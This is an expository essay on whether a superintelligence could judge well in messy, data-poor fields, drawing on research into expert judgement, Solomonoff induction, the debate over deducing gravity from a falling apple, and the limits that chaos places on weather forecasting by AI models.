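# Can a superintelligence learn to judge messy, data-poor domains?

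## What reliable judgement depends on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. This definition does not settle what such a mind could do in fields where even the best people judge badly. Some of those fields are messy, meaning that cases differ, many causes act at once, and outcomes are hard to score. Some are also data-poor, meaning that few cases of the outcome that matters are on record, however much other data exists. An intelligence service may hold millions of intercepted messages but have only a handful of surprise attacks to learn from.

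People with long careers in messy, data-poor fields often do no better than beginners. They may have seen too few cases, or they may think about the cases in the wrong terms. Or the outcomes may be close to unpredictable, in which case even a superintelligence would not do much better. What a superintelligence could achieve depends a good deal on which explanation is right. Much of the evidence comes from studies of human experts.

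### Good and bad judges of risk

In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about expertise because they had studied different kinds of domain. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static domains such as physics.

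Shanteau divided professions by how well their experienced members perform. The good performers are weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The poor performers are clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, astrologers, student admissions officers, court judges, behavioural researchers, counsellors, personnel selectors, parole officers, polygraph judges, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Both groups include professions that estimate the chances of uncertain events, such as weather forecasters and insurance analysts in the first and parole officers and intelligence analysts in the second.

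In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2017 Physica Scripta paper that reprints the list, Kaj Sotala attributes the difference largely to feedback, meaning information about whether an earlier judgement was right. A weather forecaster repeats the same task with the same criteria, soon learns whether each forecast was right, and can review misses with formal tools. An intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time, often never learns the answer, and works on social and cultural questions that are hard to score objectively. Likewise, an insurer writes thousands of similar policies and counts the claims, while a parole officer may wait years for an outcome and never finds out what a prisoner who stayed inside would have done after release.

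Shanteau also thought that experts do better with things that don't change. Weather is an awkward case for that idea, since the atmosphere changes constantly and forecasters are still on his list of experts who perform well. Repetition and prompt feedback seem to have mattered more.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when to trust an expert's intuition. The two came from opposing camps. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition goes right. They agreed that the domain must first have high validity, meaning "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", or between cues and the results of possible actions. The expert must also have had long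 practice, with quick, clear feedback on whether their judgements were right.

A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, and a sick infant gives signs before an infection becomes obvious, so fire commanders and nurses have something to learn. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, whose work Kahneman and Klein describe, interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, but could not at first say how. Predicting the prices of individual shares is at the other extreme, as is long-range political forecasting, which Kahneman and Klein call impossible. High validity does not require certainty, however, since a good poker player loses many hands and still comes out ahead.

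Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, of good and poor expert performance, and Kahneman and Klein believe that such mixed results are the rule. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether people can become skilled at a particular task than whether a whole profession is skilled.

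Simple formulas have already beaten people at some low-validity tasks. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinical judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The rules were still often wrong. Much of their advantage came from consistency, because people who see the same file twice often reach different conclusions. In 1970, Goldberg showed this by fitting a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they copied, without any new data about patients or new understanding of them.

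These studies produced no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula had found. Kahneman and Klein infer that people find simple, valid cues when they get enough practice and feedback. This is evidence against expecting a superintelligence to find much that experts have missed, but only modest evidence, because simple formulas could hardly have revealed complicated patterns. Building a formula also requires a reliable list of variables, a measurable outcome, a set of similar cases and stable conditions. Messy, data-poor domains are short of most of these.

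### How far a better mind could go

A superintelligence would begin with reasoning power, which is different from expertise. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler treat expertise as the product of experience and training, and add that experience gives accurate feedback only where the task is predictable. The question is then how far reasoning power could make up for missing experience.

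Sotala, drawing heavily on Klein's work, argues that expertise consists of mental representations and the ability to run mental simulations with them. A representation here means the set of features, concepts and causal structure that a mind uses to describe a case. One of Klein's stories shows how a good representation can help. A fire lieutenant took a crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than a small fire should have made it, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into a basement fire that nobody had suspected. The fire had not matched the lieutenant's detailed expectation of how kitchen fires behave.

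Simulation matters most when the situation is unfamiliar and the expert has to work out what would follow from each possible action. Klein put the usual limit of human simulations at about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that working memory was the reason. Sotala argues that a machine with more working memory could build much larger simulations, follow several lines of enquiry at once, and correct an explicit model whenever a prediction failed.

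Sotala's most important claim about messy domains is that validity depends partly on who is judging. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, with almost no identifiable cues, until meteorological theory gave it much higher validity. Youyou and colleagues found in 2015 that software could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. A more capable mind might therefore be able to judge well in a field that looks hopeless to people. In the abstract of the paper's 2016 preprint, Sotala suggested that AI might end up "mastering domains which are currently too hard for humans". The abstract of the revised version keeps only the milder claim that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence.

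Kahneman and Klein use "validity" differently, to mean a property of the environment, so a cue can be valid before anyone knows about it. In this sense, meteorologists discovered existing regularities, and the claim becomes that other fields have undiscovered regularities too. That is plausible, but weather is an unusually favourable example. Forecasters gained instruments and observing stations as well as theory, and they could test their predictions every day. The same progress is harder to imagine in a field where predictions can be tested only once a decade.

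Sotala partly answers the shortage of tests by suggesting that feedback can come from records. Chess players spend more time guessing the next move in published grandmaster games, and then looking it up, than they spend playing live opponents. A machine could do the same with archives of human conversation, which are enormous. It might also have greater sample efficiency, needing fewer examples than people do to reach a given accuracy. But there are few records of surprise attacks to learn from, however fast a machine can read them.

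In a 2016 discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quoted at length in Sotala's preprint, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence doubts that extra intelligence would improve foresight much. The computation needed to simulate the world exactly grows exponentially, so anyone who predicts has to simplify. Simplifying introduces errors, which accumulate as the prediction runs forward until, past some horizon, they outweigh everything the predictor knew. "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance," Lawrence writes, "because uncertainty dominates." On this argument, there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be, much as there is to how precisely anyone can machine a part.

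Sotala accepts that the horizon exists but sees no reason to think humans are close to it. The evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, whose organisers identified "superforecasters" by their record of unusually accurate forecasts. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other entrants predicted events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably did not weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. If that is right, forecasting three times as far ahead did not take exponentially more thought.

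Much depends on the task. Lawrence's argument is about predicting the future, and it is strongest over long horizons and in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. A doctor diagnosing a rare disease has to recognise something already present rather than predict the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from the research group AI Impacts, uses "low ceiling" to describe tasks so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them. Where Lawrence is right, the task has a low ceiling. Neither side's general argument establishes how high the ceiling is in a given field, or what keeps people below it.

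### Too few cases, or the wrong description

Suppose an analyst is bad at predicting coups. The problem may be data volume, meaning that the analyst thinks about coups in sensible terms but has seen too few to know how much weight each warning sign deserves. In that case, more cases would help. The problem may instead be representation, meaning that the analyst's terms leave out whatever drives coups. A thousand more cases described in those terms would then change very little.

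Kahneman and Klein retell an example from Robin Hogarth in which plentiful experience made judgement worse. An early-twentieth-century physician often had hunches that particular patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The hunches kept coming true because the physician did not wash between patients and was spreading the disease. Every new case strengthened the physician's confidence in the hunches, and more cases would not have corrected it as long as the physician overlooked the possibility of causing the infections.

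A learner also brings a prior, which is whatever it assumed or learned elsewhere before seeing data from the domain. A good prior can substitute for many cases, but a bad one leads to errors. A few of the signs that the neonatal nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who applied the habits of adult medicine would have drawn the opposite conclusion from them. In machine learning terms, newborns would have been out of distribution for that doctor because they were unlike the cases the doctor had learned from.

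### Three parts of a judge's error

Statistics can separate these explanations, but it needs a measure of error. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

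Let R stand for the Brier score that a way of forecasting would earn on average over a very large number of cases. Let *j* be the judge. Let *p* be a perfect judge who has the same information and always states the true probability. Let *b* be the best forecaster who describes cases in the same terms as *j*, but who has set the weight on every feature as well as those terms allow. Then:

R(*j*) = R(*p*) + [R(*b*) − R(*p*)] + [R(*j*) − R(*b*)]

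R(*p*) is irreducible uncertainty, the error that even a perfect judge with the same information would make. The first bracket is approximation error, which occurs when the model cannot express the true pattern, however many examples it sees. The last bracket is estimation error, which comes from having too few examples to fit the model well. The formula is true because the terms cancel, and it is useful because different remedies act on different parts of it.

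| Remedy | Irreducible uncertainty | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More past cases | No effect | No effect | Falls |
| More facts about each case | Falls if the facts are informative | Can go either way | Tends to rise |
| Better representation | No effect | Falls | Often falls |
| More computation | No effect | Can fall, because richer models become affordable | Can fall, because the judge can average over many models that fit |

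"More data" can mean more cases or more facts about each case. Only new facts can lower the irreducible part, since what counts as irreducible depends on what the judge knows. But the judge has to learn how much weight to give each added fact, so estimation error tends to rise unless the number of cases grows too. Inconsistency of the kind Goldberg found also falls in the last bracket, but correcting it requires applying the same rule every time rather than adding cases.

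In the simplest textbook case, a linear formula with *k* weights fitted to *n* cases, estimation error is roughly proportional to *k* divided by *n*. A representation that leaves less to learn can therefore make up for scarce data. Ten yes-or-no warning signs can combine in 1,024 ways, so a judge who treats each combination separately has 1,024 probabilities to learn. A judge who assumes that only the number of signs matters has 11. A few hundred cases may be enough if that assumption is right, but if it is wrong, it increases approximation error while reducing estimation error. Learning capacity, or how many different patterns a model could fit (roughly, its size and flexibility), involves the same trade-off. More capacity lowers approximation error and, on the classical account, raises estimation error.

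The value of computation is harder to determine. Lawrence (2021), in *Uncertainty, Procrastination and Artificial Intelligence*, describes prediction as the result of using computation to combine data with a model. On this account, computation is most useful to someone who already has the data and the model. Chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, so a strong player's mistakes come mainly from failing to work out the consequences of moves. The coup analyst, however, cannot see most of the relevant facts and has no agreed rules to calculate from.

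### How much room there is to improve

Take an event whose true probability is 0.3, given everything that the forecasters can know beforehand. A forecaster who states a probability *q* can expect a Brier score of

0.3 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.7 × *q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.3)²

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 0.3 and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 0.5 about everything has an expected score of 0.25. Intelligence, past cases and computing power could improve that person's expected score on such events by at most 0.04. Someone who says the event will definitely not happen is right 70% of the time but has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than always saying 0.5.

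Suppose a new test divides these events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 0.1 and the other with a probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster who has the test expects a score of 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. This forecaster and the one who says 0.3 every time are both perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated while knowing rather little about individual cases.

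Some studies add the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", which doubles every score. On that scale, the forecaster who says 0.3 expects a score of 0.42 and the one who says 0.5 expects 0.50, so they are 0.08 apart. Sotala gives the superforecasters' score after their first year as 0.25 on the doubled scale, which is 0.125 on the single one. A reader who took the 0.25 as a single-scale score would conclude that they had been guessing, because a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on that scale.

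Small gaps are also hard to detect, because luck moves the score on a single event by far more than 0.04. If the events are independent, it takes about 84 of them before the perfect forecaster's expected lead over the person who says 0.5 is twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far luck moves an average. Against a rival who says 0.4, it takes 336. A field that produces ten such events a year would need more than thirty years of outcomes to distinguish the perfect forecaster from that rival, whether the forecasters were people or machines.

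## A thought experiment: physics from three frames of a falling apple

Physics is about as far from messy as a subject can be. Its laws are short and hold everywhere, so if intelligence can make up for missing data in any domain, it should be able to do so in physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, made a well-known claim of this kind in *That Alien Message* (2008). He imagined a Bayesian superintelligence, one that revises its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, hooked up to a webcam. He claimed that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis". Einstein's theory might rank below Newton's, but it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". The superintelligence might even guess it from the first frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

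The claim is the moral of a short story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. They stop after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half later. Scientists eventually work out that the bits are a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and shows movement, a third shows how the movement changes, and by the fifth the scientists know almost exactly what to expect. Three frames seem like a lot of data if a civilisation spends ten years on each, but a writer can make sure that a fictional message contains enough to decode.

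Members of the forum LessWrong later tried something similar with a real binary file and solved it in two days, though they were allowed two weeks. In *contest an alien message*, a sceptic complained that the file used a trivial encoding, a standard computer format for numbers. The sceptic's doubts had been about arbitrary files that nobody had designed as puzzles.

### The ideal learner behind the claim

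Yudkowsky compared the scientists in the story with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method takes a sequence of bits, such as a camera's output, and gives a probability for the next bit.

The learner starts with every program that a general-purpose computer could run. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, it divides the total weight of the remaining programs that output a 1 next by the total weight of those that output either a 1 or a 0.

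Suppose there were only two programs. One is 5 bits long and prints zeros forever, while the other is 12 bits long and prints ten zeros, then ones forever. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 128 to 1. After ten zeros, both programs still fit the data, and the learner gives another zero a probability of 128/129, or about 99%. If a one arrives instead, the learner discards the shorter program and expects ones from then on.

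Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the full method, with all its infinitely many programs, makes a limited amount of error. Let *m* be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, and let *q* be the learner's probability. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the result as:

expected total of (*q* − *m*)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true process, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. There is also a small constant that depends on the choice of computer. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. Over a million predictions, the average squared gap would be below 0.00035. (Some papers count the gap for both symbols, and so give the bound without the half.)

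The squared gap also equals the learner's expected Brier score minus a perfect judge's. The bound therefore limits approximation and estimation error combined, but does not affect irreducible uncertainty.

Such a learner gives every program some weight before the first frame arrives, including programs that calculate with Einstein's equations. It therefore considers general relativity automatically, and the important question is how much weight those programs have after the third frame compared with other programs.

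### What the bound leaves open

If the sequence comes from a fair coin, the learner soon gives heads a probability close to 0.5 on each flip, which is correct but doesn't help it guess the next flip. Programs that happen to contain the right list of past flips still fit the data, but their predictions for the next flip split evenly between heads and tails.

The bound also limits only the total error, not when it occurs. Someone who always predicts 0.5 has a squared gap of at most 0.25 each time, so their total stays within 347 for the first 1,386 predictions. For a process of 1,000 bits, the bound therefore does not guarantee that the ideal learner will beat that person within those predictions. In a field with ten yes-or-no outcomes a year and nothing else to learn from, 1,386 predictions would take almost 139 years. Knowledge from elsewhere can shorten the wait, because describing a process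 may take far fewer bits when the learner already knows a lot about the world.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, since some programs run forever without printing anything and no general method can identify them all. There are also many possible Solomonoff learners, because program length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language acts as a prior. In most languages, "zeros forever" is shorter than "ten zeros, then ones", but Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that someone could design a language in which it is longer. A learner using that language might expect a one after ten zeros.

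The usual answer is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. Two languages can disagree about a program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that natural programming languages should have short translators, but also that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Even a fixed difference matters a lot when the learner has only three frames. Neth also shows that computable approximations to Solomonoff induction, unlike the ideal versions, do not always come to agree. A real machine would have to use an approximation, so the usual answer may not apply to it.

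*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a further difficulty for agents that act on their predictions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff-style predictions, can go wrong indefinitely if it has a bad prior, because it never explores enough to find its mistake.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much prediction error increases when a learner is slightly worse than ideal. The shortfall, η, is the average number of extra bits the approximate learner would need to encode the data. Averaged over all environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, the extra squared error is at most roughly proportional to η. But in a single environment of complexity *K*, it can be as large as η × 2^*K*, up to a constant factor, so it can double with each extra bit of complexity.

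Their proof replaces the ideal learner's predictions with 50–50 guesses for a while after one very unusual opening sequence. This hardly affects its average performance. But in an environment that always begins with that sequence, the learner makes all of the bad predictions. An AI with excellent average scores could likewise do very badly in a rare and complicated field. Li and Teng find that the possible damage shrinks if training gives more weight to such environments, which is hard to do when few cases exist.

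### Why a learner needs a prior

Solomonoff induction depends on a preference for short programs, and some such preference is unavoidable. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner that classifies cases as yes or no gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right, on average, across all possible problems weighted equally.

With two unseen cases, the possible answers are yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Whatever a learner guesses, it gets one of the two right on average across the four. Past cases don't help, because for every problem in which a pattern continues there is another in which it breaks. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose learner can exist and that research should focus on particular domains.

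*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) replies that the equal weighting is unrealistic. Almost all possible datasets are patternless, whereas real datasets usually compress well. At most one in about 520,000 strings of bits has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. The team turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and neural networks designed for photographs still learned from them. The language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and even untrained language models assigned somewhat higher probabilities to the simple ones.

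This is good evidence that one learner can work across many fields, but it comes mainly from fields with plenty of cases. A pattern shortens the description of a dataset only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. Two hundred yes-or-no outcomes take 200 bits to write out, so a rule that takes 5,000 bits to state cannot shorten their description, even if it is true. A learner would need to know most of the rule already to learn the rest from those outcomes.

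### What three frames contain

In 2023, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, published a reply to the apple passage. Titotal takes the passage to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but the weaker reading leaves little to dispute, since random typing could also produce Newton's equations without deducing them.

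A webcam records each point in the image as three numbers, which measure the brightness of the light through a red, a green and a blue filter. titotal grants that a superintelligence might decode these numbers and learn a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. That suggests the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object.

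A third frame makes it possible to calculate the apple's acceleration. If its heights in the three frames are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and the time between frames is *t*, the acceleration is (*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / *t*². Three frames give only this one value, so they can't show whether the acceleration is constant. Later frames could, but they would soon become repetitive. As titotal puts it, in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one.

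Newton's theory also requires that masses attract each other. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller because the calculation omits dividing by the apple's mass, but correcting this does not undermine the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

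On the film, two apples would fall side by side, which many explanations fit. The ground might pull on everything equally, objects might accelerate naturally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Even a learner that thought of it would have no reason to prefer a force that weakens with the square of the distance to one that weakens with the cube.

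The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was fainter still, and none of it appears in a film of an apple. Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives an older figure of 38), and starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun.

titotal had also played a trick on readers. The pictures of an apple and grass in the post were computer graphics, made by software containing neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how the scene worked.

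### Replies in Yudkowsky's defence

Some comments on the reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, defend a more modest version of the claim. One commenter observed that general relativity predicts almost the same force between everyday objects as Newton's theory does, so evidence for that force supports both. The simpler theory should then be preferred, and that might be general relativity. Its field equations fit on one line for a mind that already knows the geometry of curved spaces, and Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program takes to run.

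But it does count every line needed to turn the equations into pixels. titotal conceded that relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a mind with three pictures. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

Another defence compares the information in the laws of physics with the information in the images. One commenter guessed that the known laws would fit in less than a kilobyte, and another recalled Yudkowsky estimating about 500 bits. A few images can hold megabytes. On this view, the images contain far more data than an ideal learner needs.

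A program has to reproduce what the camera recorded, which the laws of physics alone cannot do. It must also specify a planet, an apple, a camera and the camera's position, which probably takes many more bits than the laws. A program with stranger laws could therefore be shorter overall if it produced the pixels more simply. Nobody in the discussion calculated either length, so this dispute remains open. In any case, the large number of bits in the frames is weak evidence about the laws of physics when most of those bits describe the apple's skin.

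Other commenters looked for evidence about physics in the apple itself. A purely Newtonian universe could not support the chemistry that apples depend on, so an apple's existence might be evidence against Newtonian physics. A full spectrum of the light from the apple would also be informative, although three colour filters do not provide one. These are sensible places for a superintelligence to look, but it would have to work out from first principles which universes contain apples, and that takes vastly more computation than fitting a curve to a fall.

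The comparison with astronomy is more useful for messy domains. Astronomers can detect a distant planet from a slight, regular dimming of its star, and can estimate what the star is made of from its light. As a commenter pointed out, they cannot locate islands on the planet or say what its inhabitants find beautiful. Simple laws can let people infer a lot from a little data, but not particulars like these. titotal replied that even the successes rely on centuries of experiments on Earth. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another post on the apple passage, argues more generally that a mind can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

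### When noise hides the formula

*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2023) tested when data are enough to identify a law. The researchers chose a formula with two input variables, calculated its output at 25 to 400 random points, and added random noise. A program called the Bayesian machine scientist then searched for the formula that gave the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If another formula gave a shorter description than the true one, they counted the true formula as unlearnable from that dataset.

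They made 40 datasets at each noise level. For one formula with 100 points, the true formula always won when the noise was low. It began to lose when the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.6, and above 2 it lost on almost every dataset. Above about 3, the search mostly returned trivial answers, such as a constant.

The team also derived an approximate upper limit on the noise at which the true formula can still win. For 100 points or more, it is:

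noise limit ≈ √[*V* × *N* / (2*D* + (*k* − 1) × ln *N*)]

*V* is the variance of the true formula's output over the observed range, *N* is the number of points, and *k* is the number of adjustable constants in the formula. *D* is how much longer the formula is than a trivial one, in units of about 1.44 bits. If *V* is 1, *D* is 5 and *k* is 3, the limit is about 2.3 with 100 points and 4.3 with 400. Quadrupling the data therefore nearly doubles the tolerable noise, and with unlimited data any finite amount of noise is tolerable.

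Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that beyond the transition no method can learn the true formula from the data alone. This applies to a superintelligence too, but only for a given dataset and a given prior over formulas. A mind with good reason to expect the right kind of formula would start with a smaller *D* and could succeed where the program failed. The program also had only two inputs to consider and was able to write down the true formula, which made its task easier than that of an analyst of coups, who can't count on either advantage.

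The program sometimes predicted well even when it failed to find the formula. At high noise, it predicted new points about as well as the noise allowed, because the noise was much larger than the difference between the true formula and a constant. Its predictions were worst, relative to what was possible, around the transition. A judge in a very noisy field might therefore not understand what drives the outcomes and still forecast them nearly as well as anyone could.

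The formula also helps explain what the film of the apple lacks. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres by the third frame. Under Newton's inverse-square law, its acceleration changes by about seven parts in a billion over that distance. *V* is therefore almost zero, and the slightest blur in the image would hide the difference between Newton's law and a constant pull.

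## Weather: chaos, and storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather became more predictable as theory and instruments improved, and forecasters can now draw on decades of detailed records. But weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring it today grow until they spoil a forecast, and the resulting uncertainty is mainly irreducible. Some dangerous storms are also so rare that the records contain nothing like them, so predicting them tests how far a learner can go beyond its data.

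### How chaos limits a forecast

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the initial error is *e* and it doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it is *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size *E*. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

horizon = *T* × log₂(*E* / *e*)

If errors double every two days, cutting the initial error a thousandfold (almost ten halvings) extends the forecast horizon by about 20 days. Another thousandfold cut adds only another 20. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who investigated chaos for AI Impacts, note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that the rate has been steady because computer power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

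Under this formula, a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length. But forecasts of the real atmosphere may have a finite limit, which is what the "butterfly effect" strictly means. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain would never reach four days, however good the instruments.

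*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Some later estimates of the limit are a little longer. In detailed simulations with nearly identical starting states, the differences stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend mid-latitude forecasts only to about 15 days.

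### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits any superintelligence that obeys the laws of physics. Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum mechanics rules out perfect knowledge of where atoms are and how they move. Chaos enlarges these uncertainties until they affect large events. A superintelligence might still find statistical patterns that people have missed, such as how often a certain kind of event occurs, but it could not recover the lost details. The argument may apply to people as well as weather, because single neurons can behave chaotically, though it is an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

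Readers on LessWrong replied that intelligence has uses besides prediction. People cope with weather they did not foresee by preparing for many kinds of weather, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. One reader would ask a superintelligence for plans that do not depend on predicting anything unpredictable. Another pointed out that if tiny disturbances have large effects, so can tiny deliberate pushes.

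In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulate the effects of such pushes. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. Using a weather model that can calculate how each starting value affects the outcome, they searched for small changes that would turn the storm west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm followed a track like Sandy's but became stronger, with its central pressure falling more than 20 hectopascals (hPa) below Sandy's. The method also worked on four other hurricanes.

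Hakim and Agrawal knew the complete state of their simulated atmosphere and could change it at will, but nobody can do either with the real atmosphere. Other readers added that steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention, and that opponents who react quickly can cancel each intervention. The replies are a good reason to think that a superintelligence could achieve a lot in a chaotic world. But they don't change how accurate forecasts can be, so they offer little to an analyst who has to estimate the chance of a coup and can't influence whether it happens.

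### What AI models learn from forty years of weather

Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most train on the years since 1979 in ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced Google DeepMind's model of the same name, one of the best known. The model takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error between its predictions and ERA5. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute, and on 90% of 1,380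 measures it beat the most accurate operational systems that issue a single forecast.

Many experts had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from data alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. It might well take that many to find a past day that closely matched the whole of today's atmosphere. But GraphCast applies the same weights all over the globe, so a storm in one region can help it forecast storms in others.

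Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models also benefit from what their training data leave out. They trained 12 networks on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks that received every variable at the finest time steps reproduced something like the butterfly effect. They also forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks that received only the slow variables at longer intervals. The official versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, show a similar pattern: the version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one with hourly steps for 2.0 days. (The hourly version also feeds its errors back into itself 24 times as often.)

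This is probably because a network can learn how small, fast motions usually affect large patterns without simulating those motions and their rapidly growing errors. More facts about each case can therefore make a forecaster worse. This shortcut also makes the models less realistic. For example, when Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run backwards, it recovered past weather usefully for 6.5 days, although friction and mixing should make that practically impossible.

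### Forecasts a month ahead, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested how long GraphCast could follow the real weather from better starting conditions. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the ERA5 record, and calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error. They then adjusted the values slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process many times. This cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, they fitted the starting values to a full 32 days of weather, and the forecasts then kept useful skill for 27.5 days.

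The method has to know the weather it is predicting, so these results are not ordinary forecasts. Vonich and Hakim present the results as proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find those conditions in time to make a real forecast. The fit is still impressive, because the method had only about 1.6% as many starting values to adjust as later values to match.

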